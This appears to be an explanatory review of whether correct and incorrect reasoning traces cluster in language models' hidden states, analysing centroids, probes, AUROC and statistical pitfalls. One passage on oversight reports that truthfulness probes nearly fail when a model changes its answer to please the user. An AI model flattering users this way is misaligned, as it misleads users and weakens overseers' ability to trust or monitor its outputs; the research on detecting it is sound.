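# Clustering of correct and incorrect reasoning traces in the hidden states of language models

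## What are reasoning traces, hidden states and centroids?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text in small pieces, usually choosing each one partly at random. A model given the same problem twice can therefore reason differently and reach different answers. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examined the vectors, or lists of numbers, that a model computes internally as it finishes an attempt. They report that the vectors from correct attempts lie close together and that those from incorrect attempts lie further away. For example, *Silence the Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in small models solving school arithmetic. If the pattern is real and general, it offers a way to guess which answers are right without already knowing the right answer.

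A reasoning trace is the text a model writes as it works through a problem, up to and including its answer. Papers also call it a trajectory, a rollout or a chain of thought. For example, suppose a model is given this problem eight times: "Sara buys three boxes of 12 pencils and gives nine pencils away. How many does she have left?" Six of the traces reach the correct answer, 27, by somewhat different routes. One multiplies 3 by 12 and subtracts nine, while another takes the nine from the first box and adds the two full boxes. The other two traces are wrong. One adds the nine instead of subtracting it and gets 45, and the other forgets two of the boxes and gets 3.

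### From text to hidden states

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. The model represents each token as a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises every token's vector. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design, called the transformer, for translation, with stacks of six layers and vectors of 512 numbers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model that many of the later studies use, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

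A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. A 200-token trace has 6,400 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, so comparing two traces requires choosing which to compare. A common choice is the hidden states of the final token, the last one before the end-of-text marker.

The final token is chosen because of attention, the step in each layer that moves information between tokens. For every token, the layer computes a weight for that token and each earlier one, then takes a weighted sum of vectors derived from them. Later tokens get a weight of zero. The hidden states in the first line of a trace therefore cannot reflect a mistake in the fourth line, whereas the hidden state at the final token can draw on everything before it. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) states that attention ensures that the last position has aggregated the whole input.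 That is a little strong, because attention gives the final token access to the whole text, but experiments are needed to show how much of it the hidden state keeps and whether that includes information about correctness.

### Distance, direction and centroid

Suppose each hidden state had two numbers instead of thousands, and the eight pencil traces ended at the points below. The numbers are invented.

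| Trace | Answer | Hidden state | Distance from (4, 4) | Cosine similarity with (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27 | (3, 3) | 1.41 | 1.000 |
| B | 27 | (4, 4) | 0.00 | 1.000 |
| C | 27 | (5, 4) | 1.00 | 0.994 |
| D | 27 | (3, 2) | 2.24 | 0.981 |
| E | 27 | (5, 3) | 1.41 | 0.970 |
| F | 27 | (4, 2) | 2.00 | 0.949 |
| G | 45 | (8, 7) | 5.00 | 0.998 |
| H | 3 | (0, 7) | 5.00 | 0.707 |

A centroid is the average of a set of vectors, taken one coordinate at a time. The first coordinates of all eight traces add up to 32, and so do the second, so the centroid of the whole set is (32/8, 32/8) = (4, 4). This is a pooled centroid, which we can calculate without knowing which answers are right. A class centroid averages only the correct traces or only the incorrect ones, so we need to know which are which. The centroid of the six correct traces is (4, 3), and the centroid of the two incorrect ones,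 G and H, is (4, 7). No trace lies at (4, 7) because G and H are eight units apart, and an average describes a scattered group less well than a tight one.

Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line distance. For trace G it is √((8 − 4)² + (7 − 4)²) = √25 = 5. With 4,096 numbers, the sum under the root has 4,096 terms. On average, the correct traces lie 1.34 from the pooled centroid and the incorrect traces lie 5 from it.

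Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It equals the sum of their coordinate-by-coordinate products, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Cosine similarity and distance can disagree badly. Trace G ties for the largest distance from the centroid in the table, yet it points in almost the same direction as the centroid, and its cosine similarity is higher than that of four of the six correct traces. Some studies first divide every vector by its length (unit normalisation), which removes the difference in length that distinguishes G here.

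### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The weakest claim such data can support is that the groups differ on average, as they do in the table (1.34 against 5). But groups with different averages can still overlap a great deal. For example, if the distances in each group follow a bell-shaped distribution and the two means are half a standard deviation apart, any statistical test will detect the difference with a few thousand traces. Yet a randomly chosen correct trace will be nearer the centroid than a randomly chosen incorrect one only about 64% of the time.

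The claim that the groups form separate clusters is stronger, because it requires a region dense with correct traces and a gap around it. In the invented data, only the correct traces form such a region. G and H are further from each other than from the centroid, so the data can fairly be described as one cluster and some strays, but not as two clusters.

The further claim that a new trace can be classified requires a rule fixed before anyone sees that trace. The rule "anything within three units of (4, 4) is correct" sorts the eight pencil traces perfectly, but only because it was chosen after seeing them. A ninth trace would test the rule, and a trace for a different problem would be a harder test, since traces for that problem may lie in a different region.

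Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the others. For example, if correct and incorrect traces filled two halves of a single continuous cloud, a straight line would classify them well even though there was no gap between them. Finding a distinct cluster also does not show that the traces in it are correct.

The standard tool for testing the classification claim is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states to predict some property. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the problems with this method. A probe may memorise its training data, so careful researchers also train one on randomly shuffled labels and check how well it performs. Even when a probe succeeds without memorising, this shows only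 that the information is present in the hidden state, not that the model uses it.

Hidden states from the same trace closely resemble each other, so a probe should not be tested on traces it was trained on. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) therefore divides the questions into five parts and scores each part with a probe trained on the other four.

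Most of the studies report their results as an AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random correct trace above a random incorrect one. The six correct and two incorrect traces in the table make 12 pairs. If the score is closeness to the pooled centroid, the correct trace ranks higher in all 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 1. If the score is cosine similarity, all six correct traces rank above H but only A and B rank above G. The correct trace then ranks higher in 8 of the 12 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC is popular because accuracy is misleading when one outcome is rare. If a model fails on 83% of cases, a probe that always predicts failure is 83% accurate, but its AUROC is 0.5.

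### Where the idea came from

The geometric part of the idea goes back to work on true and false statements by Marks and Tegmark (2023). In *The Geometry of Truth*, they fed LLaMA-2 models simple sentences such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and recorded the hidden state at the full stop. When they plotted these vectors along the two directions of greatest variation, the true statements in a dataset were visibly separate from the false ones in the larger models. They then subtracted the centroid of the false statements from the centroid of the true ones and added the resulting vector to the hidden states of false sentences about Spanish vocabulary. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a vector calculated from sentences about cities moved the model's true-or-false verdict 77% of the way to its verdict on true sentences, compared with 13% for a vector from ordinary probe training.

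*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests one way a model trained only to predict the next token could acquire a direction that separates true statements from false ones, and reproduces it in a one-layer toy model. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, so a model that can tell whether a text is mostly true or mostly false will predict the rest of it better.

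The same line of work also gave the first reasons for caution. When Marks and Tegmark used the last word instead of the full stop, the vectors sometimes grouped by that word, with sentences ending in "China" together whether true or false. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain sentences about cities and tested them on the same kind of sentence with a "not" in it. At layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes got these almost perfectly backwards, and the problem went away only in the middle layers. Marks and Tegmark also explicitly excluded correct question answering from their definition of truth. The geometry of sentences that a model reads may not carry over to solutions that it writes.

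The practice of comparing many attempts at one problem comes from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), in which Wang, Wei and colleagues sampled 40 traces per problem and took the most common answer. They hypothesized that correct traces, however varied, reach the same answer more often than faulty ones do. This method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

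Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, combined the two lines of work. They sampled ten answers to a factual question, took the last token's hidden state from a middle layer for each, and measured how widely the ten vectors spread. They treated a wide spread as a sign of error, and on most of their datasets it detected errors better than comparing the answers' wording did. The score applies to the question as a whole, so it doesn't identify which of the ten answers is wrong. They also noted that it can miss an error when the model gives the same wrong answer all ten times.

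The usual starting point for reasoning is *Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Matthes and colleagues, 2025). The study had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B write one chain of thought for each of a set of mathematics problems from three collections, and marked the answers right or wrong. Each of the six combinations of model and collection had 10,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples, split equally between right and wrong answers. The probe, a small neural network, received only the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model began writing. It predicted whether the answer would be right with 60% to 76.4% accuracy, where guessing should give 50%. BERT, an older language model given only the text, was less accurate in all six cases, by 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points.

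The low end of that range, the probe's 60% on a collection of algebra questions called AQuA, is only slightly better than the 56% it would have scored by labeling every answer "right". Human annotators re-marked Llama's test answers and found that 563 of the 1,000 on AQuA were right. The 76.4% on olympiad problems is much harder to dismiss. Waiting for the model to finish writing raised the AQuA figure to 69.4% and left the olympiad figure about the same.

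The experiment's design limits what this result can show about clustering. At the end of the prompt, all eight pencil traces have the same hidden state, because the model has processed the same words. A probe at that point can distinguish problems the model tends to solve from problems it tends to fail, but it can't distinguish trace A from trace G. Afzal and colleagues also switched off the randomness in sampling, so they had only one trace per problem. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) draws the same distinction in its title, and tests its probes only on tasks absent from their training data.

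Later studies probed hidden states during the trace itself. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) found that hidden states partway through the reasoning predict whether the next intermediate answer will be correct, and that predictions improve as that answer gets closer. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe using only the hidden state after the first step reached an AUROC of 0.787, 98% of the full-trace result. The traces have begun to diverge by the end of that step, but when a score pools many problems, much of it may still come from differences in their difficulty.

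### Why anyone wants a sign without labels

All the probes above learned from answers that somebody had marked. A pooled centroid needs no marks, and this is most of its appeal.

Comparing hidden states is hardly necessary for choosing an answer to the pencil problem, since 27 gets six votes and the two other answers get one each. But Wang and colleagues point out that voting works only where answers come from a fixed set or where there is a good way to decide whether two answers agree. Proofs of a theorem are hard to tally, but the hidden states at their final tokens can still be compared.

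Training needs a reward that identifies the better traces. A common method has the model write a group of traces for each problem, eight in the analysis by Zhang and colleagues, and reinforces the better ones. Fixed rules can provide this reward for mathematics problems with known answers, but for little else. A second language model can act as judge, but in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, which assumed a limit of two requests per second, waiting for the judge took 58% to 63% of the training time.

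The stakes are higher in oversight, where the right answer may be unknown to everyone involved. Because people cannot always verify what a model writes, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* whether its hidden states could reveal that it represents its own output as false. Their probes generalized well across five kinds of truth, from definitions to ethics, but the probes' AUROC fell to about 0.55, barely better than chance, when a model had changed its answer to please the user.

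## What is the evidence that correct traces cluster at the final token?

The most direct evidence comes from one GSM8K school arithmetic problem. Zhang and colleagues had a model answer it 1,000 times and kept the last layer's hidden state at the final token of each trace. These vectors had 1,024 numbers, which matches the hidden size of Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in their experiments. GPT-4o, a much larger model, then graded the traces.

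The 34 incorrect traces lay an average of 1.029 from the centroid, 4.13 times as far as the 913 correct ones, which averaged 0.249. Zhang and colleagues describe a dense core of correct traces with the incorrect ones scattered around it.

A ratio of four is large, but the sizes of the two groups help explain why the incorrect traces are the distant ones. There are 913 correct traces and 34 incorrect ones, so the centroid of all the traces lies only about 4% of the way from the centre of the correct group to the centre of the incorrect group. A small group that differs from the rest in any consistent way will tend to lie further from the centroid, so this distance partly measures how unusual a trace is. If the model had written 34 of its correct traces in French, those would probably have been outliers too.

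Zhang and colleagues give no spread or AUROC for these distances, so the two averages also don't show how much the groups overlap. Because distances cannot be negative, the averages imply that at most 220 of the 913 correct traces could lie as far out as the average incorrect one. Their plot suggests far fewer, but even 34 would make a trace that far out about as likely to be right as wrong.

The mean distance of 1.029 also does not show that the incorrect traces are scattered, because the mean would be the same if all 34 lay at a single point 1.029 from the centroid. The distances between incorrect traces would show whether they are scattered, but Zhang and colleagues do not report them, so the claim of scatter depends on the plot.

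### The 53 missing traces

The two groups add up to 947 traces, which leaves 53 that Zhang and colleagues do not mention. GPT-4o probably gave these an intermediate score. For a later set of plots, Zhang and colleagues count a trace as correct if it scored above 0.7 and incorrect if it scored below 0.3, and leave out those in between. In another test they raise the upper threshold to 0.9 and call the traces in between partially correct. They don't state which thresholds produced the figures of 913 and 34. Elsewhere they say GPT-4o gives only a yes-or-no verdict, but that passage is about rewards during training, so they may have graded traces in two ways.

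The missing traces could change the result considerably. If all 53 were incorrect and lay as close to the centroid as the average correct trace, the mean distance of the incorrect traces would fall to 0.55 and the ratio to 2.2. If they instead lay as far out as the other incorrect traces, the ratio would stay at 4.13 and the number of errors would rise to 87. Leaving out intermediate cases often makes two groups look more distinct than they are.

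It is also unclear what partial correctness means for a problem whose answer is one number. If GPT-4o graded the working as well as the answer, the traces in the correct group have both the right number and an explanation that GPT-4o rated highly. They might resemble each other partly because of how they are written.

### GPT-4o as the grader

With only 34 incorrect traces, a few grading mistakes matter. If GPT-4o wrongly failed 2% of the correct traces, more than half of those 34 would actually be correct. Some language models grade numerical answers better than others. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) used Gemma-2-27b as the grader in most of its experiments but switched to Gemini 1.5 Pro for GSM8K because Gemini judged numbers noticeably better.

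Grading mistakes could distort the ratio in either direction. Random mistakes would make the separation look smaller than it is, because the mislabelled traces would mostly lie near the centroid. Mistakes that depend on how an answer is written could make it look larger. For example, a trace that ends with "27 pencils" may get a different grade from one that ends with "27", and its hidden state at the final token may differ for the same reason, so both the grade and the distance would reflect the wording. Zhang and colleagues could have removed much of this doubt by checking each number against the answer key with the software they used as a comparison in their training experiments.

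Answer-checking software tends to repeat its errors within a problem. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) examined almost 25,000 groups of eight answers, each group from one model answering one mathematics problem. The checkers' errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53. At that level, eight grades carry about as much information as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7 independent ones. For answers that were small numbers, as in most GSM8K problems, the correlation was 0.38. Part of the correlation may reflect differences in difficulty between problems, and Xin did not test GPT-4o. But the result is a reason not to treat 34 grades on one problem as 34 independent pieces of evidence.

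The model may have made 34 different errors, or it may have misread the same phrase 30 times. The problem was also easy for the model, which answered it correctly in at least 91% of attempts. Even after further training, Qwen3-0.6B answered only 54% to 61% of GSM8K test problems correctly, depending on the training method. More samples from this problem would make the two averages more precise, but they could not be used to estimate how often other problems show the same pattern.

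### Groups of eight

Zhang and colleagues also tested groups of eight traces, the size they use in training, because a thousand per problem is far more than anyone would normally sample. For each GSM8K problem, they calculated a centroid with an algorithm that gives outlying traces less weight. They scored each trace by its closeness to the centroid and compared the scores with GPT-4o's grades. Traces with high grades lay close to the centroid, those with low grades were further away and more spread out, and partially correct ones fell in between.

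The main result is a Spearman rank correlation of 0.927, from a single group of eight. A Spearman correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Zhang and colleagues describe this group and two others as "representative" in the caption, but they give 0.927 as the maximum in the main text and report no average across groups.

The maximum correlation of 0.927 is hard to interpret without knowing how many groups Zhang and colleagues examined. Two random rankings of eight items reach that correlation about once in 900 tries, so if there were several hundred groups, the maximum could be about this high even if distance had nothing to do with quality. The comparison of distances across grades is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on picking out one group.

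The figure helps explain the 53 missing traces. If a grader gives only two different scores, the rank correlation in a group of eight traces cannot exceed about 0.87 unless some traces lie at exactly the same distance. GPT-4o therefore almost certainly gave at least three different scores in this test, which fits the idea that the missing traces received intermediate scores.

Zhang and colleagues also checked how often the trace closest to the centroid was the one GPT-4o rated best. They report agreement of "up to 85%" in the main text but above 85% across all groups in the appendix, so about 85% is a reasonable reading. Whether that is good depends on how often a randomly chosen trace would match, and they report neither this baseline nor how they handled ties. If GPT-4o gave its top grade to one trace in each group, a random choice would match 12.5% of the time, and 85% would be excellent.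 If several traces shared the top grade and any of them counted as a match, a random choice would match much more often. On a problem like the one in the clustering study, where 91% of the traces were correct, it could match about 91% of the time.

### Other models and subjects

Zhang and colleagues made four more plots covering larger models and other subjects. One shows Qwen3-1.7B on a question from ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. The other three show Qwen3-4B on a ScienceQA question, a mathematics problem and a problem from ARB, a collection of advanced problems in several subjects. Each plot contains 1,000 traces for one question, again graded by GPT-4o. In all four, they report a compact group of correct traces with the incorrect ones spread around it.

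The plots use principal component analysis, which keeps only the two directions along which the vectors vary most. Two points are at least as far apart in the full space as they are in the plot, but points that look close may differ greatly in a direction the plot leaves out. The plots are therefore better evidence that some incorrect traces lie far away than that the correct ones lie close together.

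Zhang and colleagues give distances in all 1,024 dimensions only for the GSM8K problem. For the other four plots, they state that the incorrect traces also lay further out in the full space but give no distances, so it is unclear whether the ratio was closer to 4 or to 1.1.

The plots bring the total to five combinations of model and question. Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they chose the questions. Even if they had picked five at random, finding the pattern in all five would show, with 95% confidence, only that it holds for at least 55% of questions.

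Another plot of this kind shows less clear separation. *ARBITER* (2026), a study of why majority votes fail, tracks the hidden states of 24 traces for one example. They start in a single tight cloud, and the smaller groups separate from it first. The two largest groups become distinguishable but still partly overlap, and *ARBITER* describes similarity between hidden states as "too graded" to select correct answers directly. The early separation of the small groups is what one would expect if distance from the centre mainly reflects how rare a line of reasoning is.

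### Two explanations

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons to expect correct traces to cluster. First, the hidden state at the final token summarises the whole chain of reasoning, since attention gives it access to every earlier token. Second, correct traces arrive at the same meaning even when their steps vary, whereas incorrect traces go wrong in different ways and diverge.

These two explanations lead to different predictions. If the final hidden state is a faithful summary, traces that solve the pencil problem by different routes should remain somewhat apart, and a trace that reaches 27 through two errors that cancel out should lie away from the sound ones. If traces converge, the route should make little difference, and the trace with the canceling errors should lie in the core with the others. Both explanations can hold only if the summary omits most of the route and keeps something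 the correct traces share, which could be as simple as the number 27. Zhang and colleagues do not test any of these predictions.

The summary explanation also implies that a hidden state at the end of a trace should predict correctness better than one from before the reasoning starts. The results of Afzal and colleagues only partly support this. Using the later state improved predictions on algebra questions but made almost no difference on olympiad problems.

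Zhang and colleagues cite neural collapse as support for convergence. In classifiers, such as programs that label images, the vectors for each class shrink towards that class's average late in training. But this happens to every class, so it doesn't explain why incorrect traces would scatter. The analogy also doesn't separate correct from incorrect traces at the final token. A language model learns to predict the next token, so its "classes" are the possible next tokens, and here the next token is the end-of-text marker whether the answer is right or wrong. Taken literally, neural collapse implies that all the traces should converge at this point.

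Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) raise the same doubt with a much broader sample in *Right Makes Might*. They compared pairs of traces from Qwen3-4B on 1,000 mathematics problems, with ten traces per problem. At the final token, they found that the similarities of correct and incorrect pairs overlapped, with "no useful structure". They attribute the similarity that remains there to formatting, but they found that correct traces were more alike at the anchor token, just before the model writes its answer. Their result does not directly contradict the ratio of 4.13, because they measured cosine similarity between pairs of traces, while Zhang and colleagues measured distance from a centroid.

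## How is distance to a centroid calculated, and what changes the result?

To quantify how far apart correct and incorrect traces lie, a researcher picks a hidden state from each trace, decides whether to normalise it, computes a centroid, measures distances and summarises them. The researcher's choices at each step can make the same traces look well separated or badly mixed.

Zhang and colleagues measure distance from a pooled centroid, while Wang and colleagues compare pairs of traces. *CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses labelled traces from many problems and calculates an activation delta for each trace at every layer, which is the hidden state at the end of the reasoning minus the one at its start. It averages the deltas of 10,000 correct traces and 10,000 incorrect traces separately to get a centroid for each class, then labels a new trace correct if its deltas are closer to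 the correct centroid.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | Final token, last layer | Mainly the anchor token, last layer | Activation delta, all layers |
| Unit normalisation | In the algorithm, but unclear for the ratio of 4.13 | Yes | No |
| Compared with | Pooled centroid for the problem | Other traces for the problem | Two class centroids from many problems |
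| Measure | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance, averaged over layers |

Averaging over layers gives more influence to layers with long vectors, because distances there are larger. Subtracting the starting state doesn't change the Euclidean distances between traces for the same problem, because they share a starting state and all shift by the same amount. It makes a difference only when a centroid combines several problems, or when the researcher normalises afterwards.

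### Normalising and centring

For two vectors a and b of length 1, Euclidean distance and cosine similarity carry the same information:

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2(a · b) = 2 − 2 cos(a, b)

The Euclidean distance between two unit vectors is 0 when they point the same way, about 1.41 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Zhang and colleagues report average distances to the centroid of 0.249 for correct traces and 1.029 for incorrect ones. If these distances come from unit vectors, they correspond to cosine similarities with the centroid of about 0.97 and 0.47.

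Zhang and colleagues do not say clearly whether they normalise the hidden states before measuring distance. They write that they measured distances "directly in the original high-dimensional space", and the formula they give there uses the unnormalised hidden state. But the algorithm they say they used for the groups of eight normalises every vector first. The small distances they report suggest that they used vectors normalised to length 1. A distance of 0.249 across 1,024 coordinates is a typical difference of only 0.008 per coordinate. Qwen3 models rescale the last layer's output so that its coordinates have a typical size of 1, then multiply each by a learned factor, so unnormalised hidden states would probably have to be almost identical to lie that close together.

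The formula also allows a rough comparison of Zhang and colleagues' result with Wang and colleagues', although the two studies used different tokens and problems. In a large group of unit vectors with an average pairwise cosine of r, the average cosine with the group's centroid is about √r. Wang and colleagues found r ≈ 0.84 for correct traces at the anchor token, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.92 with the centroid and a distance of about 0.41. If Zhang and colleagues used unit vectors, the correct traces for their one problem were closer together, with r ≈ 0.94.

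Centring the hidden states can also change the result. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026), for example, subtracts the average hidden state of a response from each of its hidden states before any geometric analysis. Subtracting one fixed vector from every trace does not change Euclidean distances, but it can greatly change cosine similarities. In the pencil example, trace A at (3, 3) is correct and trace G at (8, 7) is wrong, and their cosine similarity is 0.998. Subtracting the pooled centroid (4, 4) moves them to (−1, −1) and (4, 3), which changes their cosine similarity to −0.990.

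### Zhang and colleagues' iterative centroid

A simple average gives every trace the same weight, so in a group of eight a single stray can pull the centroid noticeably towards itself. Zhang and colleagues use an algorithm that repeatedly reduces the weight of distant traces:

1. Divide each hidden state by its length: uᵢ = hᵢ / ‖hᵢ‖.
2. Average the uᵢ and divide the result by its own length. This is the first centroid, c.
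3. Measure each distance, dᵢ = ‖uᵢ − c‖, and calculate the standard deviation σ of these distances. A constant of 10⁻⁸ keeps σ above zero.
4. Give each trace the weight wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ²/2σ²), so that the weights add up to 1.
5. Form the new centroid, c = Σwᵢuᵢ / ‖Σwᵢuᵢ‖.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 five times, or stop sooner if the result has settled to within 10⁻⁶.
7. Score each trace as Rᵢ = (d_max − dᵢ) / (d_max − d_min), where d_max and d_min are the largest and smallest distances in the group.

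Suppose seven traces lie 0.25 from the first centroid and one lies 1.03 from it, roughly the averages that Zhang and colleagues report. The mean distance is 0.3475 and σ is 0.258. Before scaling, each of the seven gets a weight of exp(−0.47) = 0.625, and the outlier gets exp(−7.97) = 0.00035. The outlier's share of the total weight is about 0.008%, compared with 12.5% in a simple average. Some software calculates the standard deviation by dividing by seven instead of eight, which raises the share to 0.02%. In both cases, the outlier has practically no influence on the next centroid.

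When there is no outlier, the algorithm can give nearly all the weight to one trace. Suppose seven traces lie at a distance of 0.25 from the centroid and the eighth at 0.23. The distances hardly vary, so σ is only 0.0066, and the weight formula compares σ with the distances themselves instead of with the differences between them. The trace at 0.23 gets practically all the weight and becomes the new centroid. In the next round its distance is zero, and if the other seven are about equally far from it, it keeps about 93% of the weight. Even in a group of eight good traces, the "consensus" can therefore be a single trace that happened to start slightly closer to the middle. Zhang and colleagues also list a temperature of 0.5 that appears in none of their formulas, so their code may weight traces somewhat differently.

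Step 7 discards the scale of the distances, so the nearest trace always scores 1 and the furthest 0, whether the group contains four errors or none. The centroid also lies closer to the majority of traces, even when those traces are wrong.

Zhang and colleagues compared this iterative centroid with three alternatives by training models on GSM8K with each. The first was a simple average. The second used k-means to sort the traces into two clusters, then measured distance to the better one, though they don't explain how to tell which is better without labels. The third scored a trace highly if it resembled other high-scoring traces. The iterative centroid did best at all three model sizes, with accuracy 4.1 to 5.4 percentage points above the simple average. These results are indirect evidence about the geometry, because they measure the trained models' accuracy, not how well each method separates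 correct traces from incorrect ones. Zhang and colleagues don't report a comparison without normalisation.

### How the share of correct traces changes the ratio

The distance ratio depends on the share of correct traces because a pooled centroid lies closer to the larger group. To estimate the effect, suppose the centres of the correct and incorrect groups are a distance D apart, and both groups have the same spread s, defined as the root-mean-square distance of a group's traces from its centre. If a share p of the traces is correct, the pooled centroid lies on the line between the two centres, (1 − p)D from the correct one and pD from the incorrect one.

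A trace's squared distance from the pooled centroid has a part from its scatter and a part from the position of its group's centre. The cross term between them averages to zero, because traces scatter evenly around their own centre. The root-mean-square distances from the pooled centroid are therefore:

- √(s² + (1 − p)²D²) for correct traces
- √(s² + p²D²) for incorrect traces

With s = 1 and D = 2, they come to:

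| Share correct (p) | Correct traces | Incorrect traces | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.964 | 1.00 | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| 0.75 | 1.12 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 2.06 | 1.02 | 0.50 |

The top row uses the share in Zhang and colleagues' clustering study (913 of 947). The incorrect traces lie more than twice as far from the centroid as the correct ones, although both groups are equally tight. On a problem the model usually gets wrong, the same geometry would make the correct traces the outliers. An average ratio over many problems therefore partly reflects how many of them were easy, so reporting the ratio separately for each level of p would be more informative.

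The same formulas give a ratio of 4.13 for two equally spread-out groups whose centres are separated by 4.2 times that spread. They give about the same ratio for two groups with the same centre if the incorrect traces are about four times as spread out as the correct ones.

Measuring each group's distances from its own centre would distinguish these cases. Statisticians treat a difference in centre and a difference in spread as separate questions, and Roy, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DTH*, argue that comparing average spreads can also miss differences between groups. They compared gut bacteria in 32 patients with Crohn's disease and 20 with ulcerative colitis. Three tests based on average distances found no significant difference in spread (p-values of 0.10 to 0.13). Their own test compares the whole distribution of distances within each group, and it found a significant difference (p =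 0.024). Incorrect traces could differ from correct ones in the same way if a few were unusually far from their group's centre and the rest were at ordinary distances.

Class centroids avoid the problem with p, since each depends on only one group, but they require labels.

### Separation by chance

Two class centroids will almost never coincide, even if correctness has nothing to do with the hidden states. The average of n randomly chosen traces typically misses the true centre by s/√n, so the typical gap between the averages of two random groups is:

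√(s²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

With s = 1, this comes to 0.17 for groups of 913 and 34, and nearly all of it is due to the smaller group. For groups of six and two, as in the pencil example, it is 0.82.

Brain researchers also compare averages of noisy measurements, so they have dealt with this problem for years. Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam (2016), in *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances*, note that distances between estimated patterns exceed zero even when the true distance is zero. The excess grows with the noise, so it also distorts ratios of distances. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (2020) explains that the estimated squared distance equals, on average, the true squared distance plus the variance of the estimated difference.

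Their remedy would also work for traces. One splits each group at random into halves A and B, subtracts the incorrect centroid from the correct one within each half, then multiplies the two difference vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. Chance errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel on average, and the sum estimates the true squared gap. The estimate can be negative, as should sometimes happen when the true gap is zero. *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis* (Caplette and Lippé, 2026) shows that the calculation amounts to the average squared distance between groups minus the average squared distance within them, using pairs from different halves.

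If the 10,000 traces that Liang and colleagues have in each class were all independent, the gap expected by chance would be only 0.014 times the spread. It is actually higher, because they sampled 32 solutions per problem, but chance is unlikely to be their main difficulty. The larger difficulty is that they plot the gap between centroids at each layer without plotting the spread. The gap grows with depth, but if the vectors doubled in length from one layer to another, the gap would double and the classes would overlap as much as before.

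A permutation test estimates the gap expected by chance without a formula. The researcher shuffles the correct and incorrect labels, recalculates the centroids and the gap, and repeats this many times. If b of B shuffles give a gap at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + b)/(B + 1), so the smallest possible p-value with 200 shuffles is about 0.005. Shuffling within each problem keeps the number of correct traces per problem fixed, so differences in difficulty between problems cannot create the result.

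Each shuffle has to repeat every step that used the labels. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), a study of how language models represent diagnostic evidence, refitted its classifier on 1,000 sets of shuffled labels and scored it each time on the same held-out data. If a setting had been tuned, the study repeated the tuning in every shuffle. A study of traces that reports its best layer should likewise search for the best layer in every shuffle, because the largest of 28 chance gaps will usually be larger than a typical one.

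Beating random groupings in a permutation test is weak evidence for clusters that an algorithm chose to be compact. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, used k-means to cluster models' mathematics solutions by their internal activity. In each of 40 combinations of model and problem source, the clusters were more distinct than all 200 random groupings of the same sizes. But k-means forms compact clusters, so it would beat random groupings even on a single shapeless cloud of points. (The paper had other evidence that the clusters were meaningful, including the effect of asking for a different solution method.) Correctness labels don't have this weakness, since they come from an answer key and not from the geometry.

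A standard permutation test for a difference in centres also gives too many false positives when the smaller group is more scattered, as Anderson, Walsh and colleagues (2017) note in *Some solutions to the multivariate Behrens–Fisher problem for dissimilarity-based analyses*. With 34 incorrect traces and 913 correct ones, the incorrect traces may well be the more scattered group. Suppose both groups have the same true centre, but the spread is 1 for correct traces and 4 for incorrect ones. The centroids will typically lie 0.69 apart, because the average of 34 widely scattered traces is imprecise. Shuffling the labels moves most of the scattered traces into the large group, so the shuffled gap is typically only 0.22. The observed gap then looks significant even though the true centres are identical. Anderson and colleagues' modified test estimates each group's spread separately, which kept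 the false-positive rate close to the intended level in their simulations.

Testing on held-out traces guards against a related error. In the pencil example, the correct centroid is (4, 3) and the incorrect centroid is (4, 7), and all eight traces lie closer to their own centroid. But the incorrect centroid is the average of just two traces, G and H. If we leave out G, the incorrect centroid moves to H, at (0, 7). G is 8 from that point and only 5.7 from the correct centroid, so the rule labels it correct. The rule also mislabels H when we leave H out.

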